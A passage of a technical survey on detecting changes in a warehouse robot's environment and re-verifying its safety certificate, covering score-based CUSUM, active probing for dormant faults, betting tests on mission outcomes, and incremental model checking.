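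Instead of comparing samples, a team can train a neural network to represent the dynamics. Networks struggle to produce properly normalised probabilities in high dimensions, but they can learn the score, which is the direction in which the next state becomes more probable, along with how steeply the log-probability rises. The normalising constant disappears from this quantity. Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh (2025), in *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels*, train one network on transitions from before a change and another on transitions from after it. For each network they compute

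$$S(y, x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \nabla_y \log p(y \mid x)\rVert^2 + \Delta_y \log p(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the present state, $y$ is the next one and $\Delta_y$ is the sum of second derivatives. The old network's value minus the new network's is negative on average before the change and positive after it, so it can replace the log-likelihood ratio in CUSUM.

In a simulated ten-dimensional process, this test raised its alarm 16 steps after the change. Chen and colleagues also applied it to recordings of human movement with 93 joint angles, where the change was a switch between activities such as running and jumping. The test needs data from after the change, which is a serious restriction. A warehouse team could wet the floor, record some missions and train a network to detect wetness, but it can't do the same for a fault that nobody has foreseen.

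The guarantees have the same form as for the kernel test and again rest on Doeblin's condition. They also require clipping each increment to a fixed limit, so that one extreme value can't dominate the sum. The bounds contain a constant that depends on $l$ and $\lambda$, which are rarely known in practice. For their plots, Chen and colleagues set this constant to 2.05 times the clipping limit. By the theorem's definition, it is at least four times that limit, so the plotted bound isn't a guarantee. Even the smallest permitted value would require a threshold nearly four times as high for the same guarantee, with a correspondingly longer delay. The measured false-alarm times are still sound evidence about that particular simulation.

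### Changes that the running policy can't reveal

All of these tests depend on the robot encountering the change. In the delay formula, $I$ is an average over the states and actions that the policy produces. If only half the robot's crossings pass over the worn part of the floor, $I$ is half as large and the delay doubles. If none do, $I$ is zero and the robot can drive indefinitely without causing an alarm. The kernel test has the same limit, because the proof that different dynamics give different pairs requires the robot to visit states where the dynamics differ.

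Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a change dormant. Suppose that a change occurs at time $\tau$ and that the robot receives its next task at time $R$. Let $\mathbb{P}^{\pi}_{T}$ be the distribution of everything that the robot observes up to time $T$ under its present policy $\pi$. The change is dormant if

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}_{\text{old},\,T} = \mathbb{P}^{\pi}_{\text{new},\,T} \quad \text{for every } T \text{ from } \tau \text{ to } R-1.$$

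If a motor has lost half its strength but the policy always sends it a command of zero, the robot moves exactly as before. The record of its runs then has the same distribution as it did before the change, so no test based on that record can detect the change, however long the record is.

A dormant change, like a model error about a corner of the warehouse that the robot never visits, is harmless until an update or a new job makes it affect the robot's behavior. If a retrained policy starts to use the weak motor, the engineer may check that policy against a model that has been wrong for months but seems to be supported by a clean monitoring record.

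The only way to find a dormant change is to do something the policy doesn't do. Suppose the warehouse robot has an emergency brake whose failure probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.5. One use of the brake gives about 130 times as much evidence of this change as one crossing gives of the change in slipperiness, so CUSUM would need only about eight deliberate brake tests. If the robot instead used the brake once in 10,000 crossings, collecting the same evidence would take about 75,000 crossings.

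Nguyen and Huynh's method chooses such experiments when many of the robot's parts may have failed and there is little time to test them. It assumes that at most one part has changed. The program has a library of short test movements, each designed to exercise one part. For each movement, it simulates the robot's response with that part intact and with a standard fault. The difference between the two responses is the fault's signature. After a real test movement, the program measures how far the robot's response deviates from normal in the direction of that signature.

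The program sorts this measurement into a few categories and uses the category to update the probability that each part is at fault. It then picks the next movement by how much the result is likely to improve later decisions, relative to the resources the movement uses. The program uses the exact size of the deviation to estimate how much strength the part has left. If the standard fault leaves 35% of normal strength and the deviation is half as large as that fault's signature, the part has lost about half of 65% and retains roughly 67%. The program uses this estimate only if the category favours a fault over no fault, and never uses it to decide which part is at fault, so an error in the estimate can't affect the search for the faulty part.

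In one comparison on simulated robots, the method detected 75.6% of the changes, and the best of seven other ways of choosing test movements detected 59.5%. The method's detection rate was 99.5% for a simple swimmer but only 16.5% for a humanoid, where one of the alternatives reached 24%. It detected about 20% of changes when there were only two test movements before the next task, and 47.5% when there were four. Active probing can in principle detect a dormant change, but on these figures, a short test session that finds nothing is weak evidence that a complex robot is intact.

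The "certificate" in the paper's title is a different kind of promise from a temporal-logic certificate. It is a lower bound on the return, the total reward that the robot can expect on a task, with later rewards counting for less. If the program predicts a mean return $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the bound at error level $\alpha$ is

$$L = \mu - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}},$$

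or about 4.4 standard deviations below the mean for $\alpha = 0.05$. The robot attempts the task if $L$ is high enough and otherwise switches to a fallback policy. A high return doesn't rule out collisions unless the reward penalises them heavily, so $L$ says nothing definite about the probability of satisfying a property.

The bound also holds only if the predictive model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated uncertainty matches its actual errors. In the comparison above, the method violated its certificates in 15.4% of cases, slightly less often than any alternative. On another set of simulated tasks, with fault severities missing from the calibration data, the violation rate was 26.7%, even though the robot fell back on the safe option in 64% of cases. A warehouse operator would benefit mainly from the diagnosis, which an engineer can use to identify the part of the model to correct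 before verifying a new policy.

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) uses probing to keep a learning robot's rewards high. It schedules regular episodes of uniformly random actions, uses them only to look for changes, and restarts the learning algorithm after an alarm. It sets the frequency of these episodes to limit lost reward, so missing a change is acceptable if the change reduces reward only slightly, whereas a team protecting a guarantee has to size its test by the margin. The warehouse robot also can't take random actions in a shared aisle, because its certificate covers only the certified policy, so its brake tests have to take place somewhere empty, between missions.

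## Monitoring whether the property is still satisfied

Slip counts and brake tests show whether the warehouse still matches the engineer's model, but the operator's requirement concerns missions. Every completed mission either satisfies or violates the property. A test on these outcomes needs no model of the floor, and it covers failures whose causes the model leaves out.

### Applying CUSUM to verdicts

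*Plasma Lab*, which describes a statistical model checker of the same name, adapts CUSUM to the satisfaction probability of a time-bounded property. The program follows one long run and checks at regular intervals whether the property holds from that moment on, recording 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The engineer supplies the initial probability of a 1 and a higher probability that would be concerning, which CUSUM uses as its old and new models. Because the program looks for a rise in this probability, the engineer has to state a safety requirement as its opposite, such as "a collision occurs".

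The developers tried the method on a simulated pig shed, which Inria's *Simulink model* describes in detail. A controller uses a fan and a heater to keep the air between 15 and 25 °C while the outdoor temperature and the number of pigs vary. Both devices break down at random during use and take a random time to repair. The property is that the air never stays outside this range for 200 consecutive time units. It held in 99 of 100 simulated runs without breakdowns and in 23 of 100 with them. The developers then also added wear to the model and used CUSUM to find when the controller became too inefficient, so that a farmer could schedule maintenance.

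When the warehouse robot's slip probability rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the share of failed missions rises from 3.9% to 5.8%. The test for this change therefore adds 0.396 to the sum for each failed mission and subtracts 0.020 for each successful one. The table compares this test with the earlier one on slips. Both allow one false alarm per 10,000 missions.

| | Test on slips | Test on mission verdicts |
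|---|---|---|
| Missions before the alarm, by the standard formula | 50 | 2,200 |
| Missions before the alarm, by the finer approximation | 27 | 650 |
| Extra failed missions before the alarm, by the standard formula | 1 | 42 |

The verdict test is slow because collisions are much rarer than slips. Recording the crossing at which each collision happened would hardly help, since the number of collisions observed would stay the same.

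The verdict test, however, does not respond to changes that do no harm. Suppose new tyres slip at 15% of crossings but grip again sooner, so that only 1.3% of slips end in a collision. The satisfaction probability is still about 0.96, but the slip test raises an alarm after about 50 missions. Suppose instead that a weak brake raises the chance that a slip ends in a collision from 2% to 3%. Missions then fail 5.8% of the time, as on the slippery floor, but the slip count stays the same. Only a test that includes collisions can detect this change, and any such test will be slow.

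Running both tests therefore makes sense. A slip alarm is a reason to recalculate the satisfaction probability, and a verdict alarm is a reason to stop the robot.

### Betting against the requirement

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but one will occur if the test runs long enough. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every mission has a similar problem, because each repetition can cross the 5% threshold by chance. A betting test instead limits the probability that a false alarm ever occurs.

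Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the risk is too high. Let $z_i$ be the loss in mission $i$, here 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and let $\varepsilon$ be the highest acceptable average loss, here 0.05. After $t$ missions the gambler's wealth is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

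The gambler chooses the stake $\lambda_i$ before seeing the outcome of mission $i$, and keeps it between 0 and $1/\varepsilon$ so that the wealth can't become negative.

With a stake of 2, a collision multiplies the wealth by 2.9 and a success multiplies it by 0.9. If exactly 5% of missions end in a collision, the average factor is $0.05 \times 2.9 + 0.95 \times 0.9 = 1$, so the bet is fair. If fewer do, the gambler loses on average. The wealth is therefore a supermartingale when the collision rate is at most 5%, like the certificate functions described earlier, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. An alarm set at a wealth of 20 then has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, even if the engineer checks the wealth after every mission and stops whenever they like. Statisticians call the wealth when monitoring stops an e-value,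 a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true.

Here is a short run on a badly damaged floor:

| Mission | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Wealth | 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.35 | 2.11 | 6.13 | 5.52 | 4.97 | 14.40 | 12.96 | 37.59 |

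The alarm comes after the tenth mission. A stake of 2 is too high for milder damage, because the wealth tends to grow only if more than about 9% of missions fail. The best constant stake against a failure rate of 5.8% is about 0.175, and even with this stake an alarm takes about 4,300 missions. At a failure rate of 10%, the best stake for that rate leads to an alarm in about 145 missions. An engineer who doesn't know how bad the damage will be can split the initial wealth among several stakes, since the total is still a supermartingale.

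The betting test needs 4,300 missions, compared with 2,200 for CUSUM, because it tests whether the failure rate exceeds the permitted 5%, while CUSUM tests whether 5.8% fits the record better than the certified 3.9%. Each mission provides only about a sixth as much evidence for the betting test as for CUSUM, but the betting test needs less evidence in total at a 5% false-alarm level.

The method requires bounded losses, but missions need not be independent or identically distributed. It tests the hypothesis that the expected loss at every mission, given everything that happened before, is at most $\varepsilon$. Timans and colleagues applied it to outlier detection and to models that predict a set of possible answers, on real data with several kinds of shift. They monitored many settings of a decision threshold at once, with one gambler for each, and discarded a setting when its gambler's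 wealth reached $1/\delta$. The guarantee holds for each setting separately, so it doesn't cover an engineer who keeps switching to whichever setting looks best. A robot team would find it hard to monitor many settings at once, because a mission shows only what happened at the braking distance the robot used, whereas in outlier detection the same data are enough to work out what a different threshold would have flagged.

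### Separating harmful from benign shifts

Changes in a classifier's inputs can also be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give an example in which points in a square belong to one class if they lie near a corner and to the other if they don't. In use, the points cluster closer to that corner than they did in training, but a classifier that has learned the boundary still works. In a second example, one class falls from 70% to 30% of cases, and a classifier that separates the two classes well is again unaffected.

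Their test therefore measures loss directly. It compares the risk $R_T$ in use with the risk $R_S$ on the original data, and the hypothesis under test is

$$R_T \leq R_S + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase that the user is willing to tolerate. The program computes an upper bound on $R_S$ from a fixed set of labelled examples. As new labels arrive, it updates a lower bound on $R_T$ that stays valid at all times. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If the two bounds have error probabilities $\delta_S$ and $\delta_T$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$.

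Estimating $R_S$ can require a lot of data. With Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that ignores how much the losses vary, estimating the robot's original failure rate to within one percentage point at 97.5% confidence would take about 18,400 missions. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that use the observed variance, which are much tighter when losses vary little. They also allow a fixed limit in place of $R_S + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$. This suits the warehouse operator, whose requirement already sets the limit at 5%.

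When the environment drifts, the test tracks the average risk since monitoring began, which responds slowly to change. If the robot completes 1,000 missions at a failure rate of 3.9% and the rate then rises to 5.8%, the average passes 5% only after more than 1,300 further missions, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty. Timans and colleagues instead test a hypothesis about each mission separately, which suits a requirement that must hold in wet months as well as on average over the year.

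Podkopaev and Ramdas contrast their approach with conformal test martingales, which also use betting but test for any change. This method scores how strange each observation is and computes the fraction of all observations so far that are at least as strange. If the observations are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Repeatedly winning bets on the fractions is evidence of a change. If the score is the robot's braking distance, though, even a floor that shortens every stop produces an alarm.

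*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to keep the speed of conformal martingales while avoiding their unnecessary alarms. Direct tests of risk tend to detect harmful shifts more slowly, according to the paper. The method weights each earlier observation by how probable it would be as the newest one under a shift that the engineer is prepared to accept. If the inputs have shifted as expected, the weighted p-values are again evenly spread and the martingale doesn't tend to grow. A separate, unweighted martingale monitors only the inputs and triggers changes to the weights.

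Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from a patient's age. When the patients become somewhat younger, the input monitor detects the shift, the weights adapt, and there is no alarm. When they become much older than any in the training data, no weighting can compensate, and the main monitor raises an alarm. When a new microbe makes the illness worse in children, the main monitor raises an alarm although the input monitor has detected no shift, so the relation between age and illness must have changed.

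A warehouse team could use the same comparison to distinguish a change in the robot's jobs from a change in the floor. The inputs would be the load and speed at each crossing, and the outcome would be whether the robot slipped. The input monitor would detect heavier loads but not a new floor polish.

The guarantee depends on the weights, which the program has to estimate from data. If the estimates are wrong, the gambler may profit from the error. Early published versions of Prinster and colleagues' theory left out a necessary assumption. They have since corrected this, and the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

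### Changes after a long quiet period

Most changes occur after months of normal operation, which is a problem because the gambler loses wealth throughout that time. With a stake of 0.175, 1,000 missions at the certified failure rate typically reduce the wealth from 1 to about 0.09. If the failure rate then rises to 5.8%, the gambler needs about 3,500 missions just to win back the loss. If the rise comes after 10,000 missions at the certified rate, the gambler needs about 35,000.

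Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, solve this by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time, who hold cash until they start. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing before it, and the total wealth can't fall below that gambler's share, whatever the others lose. If the change comes after $t_0$ observations, dividing the wealth lowers its logarithm by roughly $\ln t_0$, whereas betting a constant stake lowers it by an amount proportional to $t_0$.

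The same division works for bets on mission verdicts. With a change after 10,000 missions, it would add about 13,000 missions to the robot monitor's delay instead of 35,000. After only 1,000 missions, the constant stake would still be better, because $\ln 1{,}000$ is 6.9 and the constant stake has lost only 2.4. Liu and colleagues prove that no test that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm can avoid a delay of order $\ln t_0$ for every $t_0$. CUSUM avoids this delay because it guarantees only a long mean time to false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to turn a betting test into such a detector by starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. If each test has error probability $\delta$, the mean time to false alarm is at least $1/\delta$.

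Liu and colleagues monitor a score of each input, such as a classifier's confidence, rather than the loss. They compare every new score with a fixed reference set, because if new scores were added to the set, those from after a change would soon make one another look typical. A finite reference set is slightly wrong about the true distribution, and bets could also profit from this error, so the method deducts a small amount from each bet. With 1,000 reference scores and a standard confidence band, the average rank of new scores has to move from 0.5 to beyond about 0.543 before betting becomes profitable. Smaller shifts go undetected however long they last.

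In tests on synthetic data and corrupted photographs, the method detected changes two to five times faster than earlier conformal martingales when the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal samples. Its assumptions are stricter than those of a test on losses, because scores before the change must be independent draws from the same distribution as the reference set. Successive camera images from a moving robot don't meet this condition.

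### One collision, twenty failed verdicts

The easiest mistake in monitoring a robot is to treat dependent verdicts as independent. Suppose an engineer checks after every crossing, rather than at the end of each mission, whether the last 20 crossings were free of collisions. This yields 20 times as many verdicts, and on the certified floor 3.9% of them are still violations. But consecutive verdicts share 19 of their 20 crossings, so one collision produces 20 violations in a row. With a stake of 2, those violations multiply the gambler's wealth by $2.9^{20}$, or about 1.8 billion.

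A collision anywhere from the 3rd crossing to the 193rd then sets off the alarm. The probability of this on an unchanged floor is about 32%, more than six times the promised 5%. Ville's inequality does not apply here because its condition fails. Right after a collision, the next verdict is almost certain to be a violation, so its expected loss given the past is far above 0.05. The same error can occur with the CUSUM method in *Plasma Lab* if the program samples the run at intervals shorter than the property's time bound.

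Han, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for conformal martingales in *The Premise Is the Problem*. They monitored models that forecast the next 96 values of a series, such as electricity use or road traffic, and issue a new forecast at every step, so consecutive forecasts are scored on 95 of the same values. They also ran a synthetic test with perfect forecasts and no real change. When each forecast was scored with fresh noise, 2 or 3 of 60 runs raised a false alarm, in line with the 5% guarantee. When all forecasts shared one series of noise, 58 or 59 of 60 runs did.

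In that experiment, keeping only forecasts 96 steps apart made the scores independent again. On real data, the same spacing reduced the share of tests that raised an alarm from 63–67% to 3–4%. Some of the original alarms may have reflected real changes in the data, but the size of the drop suggests that overlap caused most of them.

For a robot, the natural unit is the whole mission. The engineer enters one verdict when each mission ends and loses very little information, because the overlapping verdicts only counted the same collisions again. Spacing out the verdicts may not be enough on a physical robot, since a hot motor or a wet tyre carries over from one mission to the next. Suppose one day in ten is wet, with a failure rate of 10%, and the rate on other days is 3.2%. The average is 3.9%, but on a wet afternoon the expected loss of the next mission is well above 5%, and a gambler who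 raises the stake after every collision can profit from this. If the operator's requirement applies to the average day, the team can use the whole day as the unit and enter the share of that day's missions that failed. The betting test accepts this share because it is a bounded loss, and the guarantee holds if the weather on earlier days does little to predict today's.

This problem affects tests on transitions less. The CUSUM test on slips compares probabilities given the current state and action, so it accounts for any dependence that passes through the state, provided the model's state includes everything relevant.

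A monitor can also raise false alarms because it is still learning. Han and colleagues tested some versions that estimated the normal size of a forecast error while running. As the estimate settled, the scores rose slowly, and each of these versions raised false alarms in all 60 runs, compared with 1 to 3 runs for versions that kept the estimate fixed. In this simulation, a warm-up of 2,000 steps before monitoring removed the false alarms.

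Learning can also hide real changes. When a series changed permanently, the adapting forecaster adjusted within 96 steps and its errors returned to normal, while the errors of the original, frozen model stayed high. A team whose robot continues to learn should therefore keep the model from certification time and keep recording its prediction errors, even if the robot no longer uses that model.

### Late, rare and missing verdicts

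A late verdict delays the alarm but needn't make it less reliable. Podkopaev and Ramdas, for example, allow labels to arrive in delayed batches and update the bound after each batch. But violations are often known before successes, which can cause false alarms. If 20 robots start their missions together, every collision is known immediately but no success is known until a mission ends, so the first verdicts are all violations. The engineer can prevent these false alarms by entering verdicts in the order the missions began and waiting for any that are outstanding.

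An increase in rare failures takes longer to detect. To detect that a failure rate has doubled from the permitted level, a betting test with an alarm at 20 needs about 15 failures, almost regardless of the level. Those failures take about 145 missions to accumulate if the permitted rate is 5%, and about 7,700 if it is 0.1%. The team can shorten the wait by scoring near misses, since the loss may be any number between 0 and 1. A collision might count as 1 and passing within ten centimetres of a person as 0.2. But the operator then has to set a limit for this new loss, and exceeding it does not prove that collisions have become too frequent.

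The cautious choice is to count missing verdicts as violations. The test will still detect real harm, but the missing verdicts use up the margin. If 2% of the warehouse robot's logs are lost, the apparent failure rate rises from 3.9% to about 5.9%, and the monitor will eventually raise an alarm about a safe robot. Counting missing verdicts as violations works only if the share of lost logs is smaller than the margin of about 1.1 percentage points.

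When a person has to watch a recording to reach a verdict, the team can review a random sample of missions. If they check one mission in ten, the alarm takes ten times as many missions to go off, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds as long as the choice of missions doesn't depend on what happened in them. Reviewing only missions that drew a complaint would violate this condition. Han and colleagues also point to recent methods that use a second model to predict errors where labels are missing, or that bound the risk from a small number of true labels.

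Without any verdicts, the team can monitor only inputs or transitions. Liu and colleagues recommend input scores here because these scores give an early warning. The team then has to investigate every alarm, including those caused by harmless changes, and will miss any fault that affects neither the inputs nor the recorded transitions.

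## Re-verifying after the environment has changed

After an alarm, the engineer can usually reuse some of the earlier verification. How much depends on what the engineer knows about the change. If the new transition probabilities are known, a model checker can often update its answer in well under a second. If the engineer knows only where the change happened, an old certificate function may still prove a weaker bound. If the location is also unclear, the robot must first collect new data under a safe controller.

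### A formula instead of a number

The warehouse robot's certificate depends on a slip probability of 0.10. If the engineer leaves this probability as a symbol $q$, the result of the model checking is a formula:

$$P(\text{no collision in 20 crossings}) = (1 - 0.02q)^{20}.$$

When new slip counts put $q$ at 0.12, evaluating the formula once gives a satisfaction probability of 0.953. If the counts only narrow $q$ to between 0.12 and 0.14, the probability lies between 0.945 and 0.953, because the formula decreases as $q$ rises. In larger models the formula may increase in some places and decrease in others, so checking the ends of an interval isn't always enough.

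Parametric model checking produces such formulas automatically. Gainer, Hahn and Schewe (2018), in *Incremental Verification of Parametric and Reconfigurable Markov Chains*, use a method called state elimination, which removes the states of a Markov chain one at a time. Before removing a state $s$, the program adjusts the probability of going from each predecessor $a$ to each successor $b$:

$$P(a,b) \leftarrow P(a,b) + P(a,s)\,\frac{1}{1-P(s,s)}\,P(s,b).$$

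The fraction accounts for runs that stay in $s$ for several steps before leaving. For the robot, removing the state "slipped" gives $(1-q) + 0.98q = 1 - 0.02q$ as the probability of crossing safely. Removing the crossings one after another leaves a single transition from the start of the mission to its end, whose probability is the product of 20 such factors.

Gainer and colleagues trace the idea to Daws, who turned the chain into a regular expression and had to keep the whole expression in memory. Hahn and colleagues later stored fractions of polynomials instead, so that common factors cancel along the way. In *On Incremental Quantitative Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, Kwiatkowska, Parker and colleagues (2014) describe the main attraction as building the expression once and then being able to evaluate it very quickly for new values.

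The method has trouble with decision processes whose actions are not yet chosen, because the work can grow exponentially. Re-certification avoids this problem because the policy is fixed. The formula can still become unmanageable if many probabilities have their own symbols, and it covers changes only in the quantities that the engineer made into symbols. If a worn brake raises the chance that a slip ends in a collision, a formula that fixes this chance at 0.02 gives the wrong answer, whereas $(1-cq)^{20}$ allows both this chance and the chance of a slip to change.

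### Recomputing only what the change affects

Even without a formula, a model checker can reuse part of its old solution. *Incremental Quantitative Verification for Markov Decision Processes* (Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu, 2011) divides the model into strongly connected components, groups of states that can all reach one another. Once a run leaves a component, it can't return, so the model checker can solve the components in reverse order, starting from those at the end of the run. Each solution depends only on that component and the ones after it.

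Suppose only the floor at the robot's fifth crossing has changed. The chance of finishing safely from any later point is unchanged, so the program keeps the 16 values $V(0)$ to $V(15)$ and recomputes only $V(16)$ to $V(20)$. If the last crossing has changed instead, the program must recompute everything except $V(0)$.

The program can also stop early. If a component's own probabilities are unchanged and the values it depends on have all changed by less than some small $\varepsilon$, then its values have also changed by less than $\varepsilon$, because each is a weighted average of the values the component depends on. Keeping the old values introduces a small error, which an engineer should subtract from the margin.

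Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested this by changing the probabilities in three randomly chosen states of several network protocols. The times below exclude the time spent finding the components, which the program has to do only once.

| Model | States | Solving all components | Updating the old solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes agreeing by shared coin flips, three processes | 729,337 | 10.5 s | 0.2 s |
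| Two stations sharing a wireless channel | 1,295,218 | 16.4 s | 0.9 s |
| Devices choosing network addresses | 2,288,771 | 191 s | 24.2 s |
| Processes agreeing by shared coin flips, two processes | 32,486 | 11.1 s | 11.2 s |

In the last case the update saved nothing, probably because the random changes landed in components that most of the others depend on. The warehouse robot would have the same problem with a worn tyre, which changes every crossing at once, or with a task that sends it round the same loop forever, which makes the whole loop one component. The formula is the better choice in such cases.

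### When the set of transitions changes

The component method allows probabilities to change, but transitions can't be added or removed. *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2012) relaxes this restriction for changes caused by a parameter in the model's description. If the description contains the rule "cross the aisle while fewer than 20 crossings are done", extending the mission to 26 crossings changes the rule's effect only in states with 20 to 25 crossings done. The program identifies those states, explores the model from there, and keeps the rest of the existing model.

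This reduced the time to build one series of 100 models from 429.5 to 44.3 seconds. On a large version of the address protocol, the time fell from 859.7 to 320.2 seconds. Forejt and colleagues also reuse the old optimal policy as the starting point in the search for a new one. That helped less. At best it cut the time from 9,334 to 4,218 seconds, and in one case the search took slightly longer. An engineer who is only checking a fixed policy doesn't need this second step.

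An unplanned change, such as a broken guard rail, has no corresponding parameter in the model. Gainer and colleagues handle such changes by choosing the order of state elimination. The engineer marks the states where the structure might change as volatile, and the program eliminates them last. After a change, all the earlier eliminations remain valid, and the program repeats only those near the change.

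For example, suppose two of the robot's 20 crossings pass a loading dock where forklifts may start to drive. Eliminating the other 18 crossings first leaves a factor of $0.998^{18}$, about 0.965. When the forklifts arrive, the engineer has to analyse only those two crossings, and the mission still meets its requirement if the chance of a collision at each is at most about 0.0076.

In the address protocol, a device sends a number of test messages before claiming an address, and each additional message adds one state to the model. Gainer and colleagues analysed every version from 1 to 200 messages. The total number of arithmetic operations, which they counted instead of running time, grew linearly rather than quadratically with the maximum number of messages. The savings were smaller for a model of clocks that synchronise the way fireflies do, where most states connect to most others. Changing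 the strength of the coupling between clocks, a single parameter, altered so many transitions that the researchers saw no way to reuse anything. A warehouse with separate aisles is closer to the address protocol, but the engineer has to guess correctly where changes might occur.

### Reclaiming a bound from the old certificate function

Sometimes the engineer knows that water has spilled in one room but not what it does to the robot. VeRecycle, the method of Lutz and colleagues, gives a bound that holds whatever happens in that room. It starts from a certificate function $C$ that is never negative and proves that the robot reaches its target safely with probability at least $\rho$. The function must satisfy three conditions:

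1. In every starting state, $C$ is at most 1.
2. In every unsafe state, $C$ is at least $1/(1-\rho)$.
3. In every state outside the target, either the expected value of $C$ falls by at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ in the next step, or $C$ is already at least $1/(1-\rho)$.

By Ville's inequality, $C$ has at most a $1-\rho$ chance of ever reaching $1/(1-\rho)$, and the robot can't be in an unsafe state unless $C$ has reached that level. In all other runs, $C$ keeps falling on average until the robot reaches its target, which must eventually happen because $C$ can't go below zero. For $\rho = 0.88$, the level is $1/0.12$, or about 8.33.

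The spill breaks the third condition, because nobody can compute an expected value in a room with unknown dynamics. VeRecycle therefore gives up on every run that enters the room. Let $m$ be the lowest value of $C$ there. A lower bound $\rho'$ makes the critical level lower, and if the level is no higher than $m$, the whole changed room satisfies the second half of condition 3. This requires

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho'} \leq m, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho' \leq 1 - \frac{1}{m}.$$

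The other conditions continue to hold as long as $\rho'$ doesn't exceed $\rho$. Outside the room the dynamics are unchanged, and so are the expected values, which look only one step ahead. The new bound is therefore

$$\rho' = \min\left(\rho,\; 1 - \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

In the earlier example of the robot with a certified probability of 0.88, suppose the change is in room 2, away from the robot's route. The bound falls to 0.70 because the function's lowest value in that room is about 3.33. Runs that start at a value of 1 reach 3.33 at most 30% of the time, so the change can affect at most 30% of them. If the function had been above 8.33 throughout room 2, the robot would have kept the full 0.88.

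Without further information, the same function cannot give a better bound. The water might stop the robot completely, in which case the expected value of $C$ in the room never falls, so the function has to be above the critical level everywhere in the room. If $m$ is below 1, there is no bound.

For a neural certificate function, the program can't compute $m$ exactly, so it uses interval bounds. If these show that $m$ lies between 3.0 and 3.6, the certified bound is 0.67, and dividing the room into smaller cells could raise it to 0.72 at most. An engineer who needs 0.80 therefore knows that more computation won't help.

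Lutz and colleagues tested VeRecycle on 63 tasks, combining nine drives between neighbouring rooms with changes in seven rooms, and repeated everything with five random seeds. For comparison, they re-certified the robot with the changed room treated as unsafe. Starting from scratch took about 919 seconds on average. Starting from the old function took about a tenth of that, and checking a bound that VeRecycle had supplied was faster still. VeRecycle was about 100 times faster than this check.

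The quality of the bounds depended on the old function. Two of the nine drives had tight functions, with low values only in the starting room and the target room. For these, VeRecycle certified 0.65 on average, compared with 0.64 for retraining the old function and 0.53 for starting from scratch. The other functions also had low values in rooms that the robot had no reason to visit, because nothing in training had pushed them up. Retraining could correct this and gave better bounds than VeRecycle. A team that expects local changes should therefore try to train functions that are high everywhere off the route, though Lutz and colleagues leave how to do this to future work.

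VeRecycle is more useful when the robot can take another route. In a longer task, the robot drives from room 0 to room 8 through rooms 1, 2 and 5, with a separate policy and certificate for each leg. The bound for the whole drive is the product of the bounds for its legs. After the spill in room 2, the bound for this route is zero. The program updates the bound for every leg, gives each leg a length of $-\log \rho'$, and finds the shortest path, which is the one with the largest product of bounds. The new route runs through rooms 3, 4 and 7, with a certified probability of at least 0.33. That is far below what a warehouse would accept, but the program found the route without any training.

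To use the method, the engineer must know which region has changed and be sure that nothing outside it has. The robot must also seldom enter that region. The function starts at 1 or less and falls on the way to the target, so it is usually below 1 along the normal route. For example, the warehouse robot's function, rescaled to start at 1, equals the number of crossings left divided by 20, so it is 0.05 with one crossing to go. If the aisle floor changes, $m$ is therefore far below 1, and VeRecycle can't reclaim any bound.

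A small change that affects the whole floor needs a different calculation. *Featurized Occupation Measures for Structured Global Search in Numerical Optimal Control* (2026) shows, for systems without randomness, that the error in a certificate's condition grows by at most the function's steepest slope times the size of the change in the dynamics. The same reasoning works for the expected fall in condition 3. If the function changes by at most 0.1 per centimetre, and the robot now ends each step at most 2 centimetres from where the model predicts, the expected fall shrinks by at most 0.2. A function whose expected fall was 0.3 everywhere is still a valid certificate, but one whose expected fall was only 0.1 may not be.

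When the old function no longer works, the engineer can try to adjust it before training a new one. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes a three-stage method. The first stage keeps the policy fixed and changes only the weights in the certificate network's last layer. Because the network's output is a weighted sum of the signals entering that layer, the conditions are linear inequalities in those weights. A solver can quickly find weights that satisfy them all or show how far the best attempt falls short. If no weights work, the second stage adjusts the policy as well. The third retrains both networks, but only for the region that has changed.

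### How much old data to keep

Everything except VeRecycle requires a description of the new dynamics. For the warehouse robot this means counting slips again, and the count is never exact. Hoeffding's inequality puts the true probability within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}}$$

of the observed frequency after $N$ observations, with probability at least $1-\gamma$. After 500 crossings and with $\gamma = 0.05$, this is 0.061, which is too wide to be useful. If the slip probability is still 0.10, the engineer needs about 2,300 crossings to show that it is below the limit of 0.128. If it has risen to 0.12, the number is about 28,000. The Clopper–Pearson interval needs only about 560 and 6,700.

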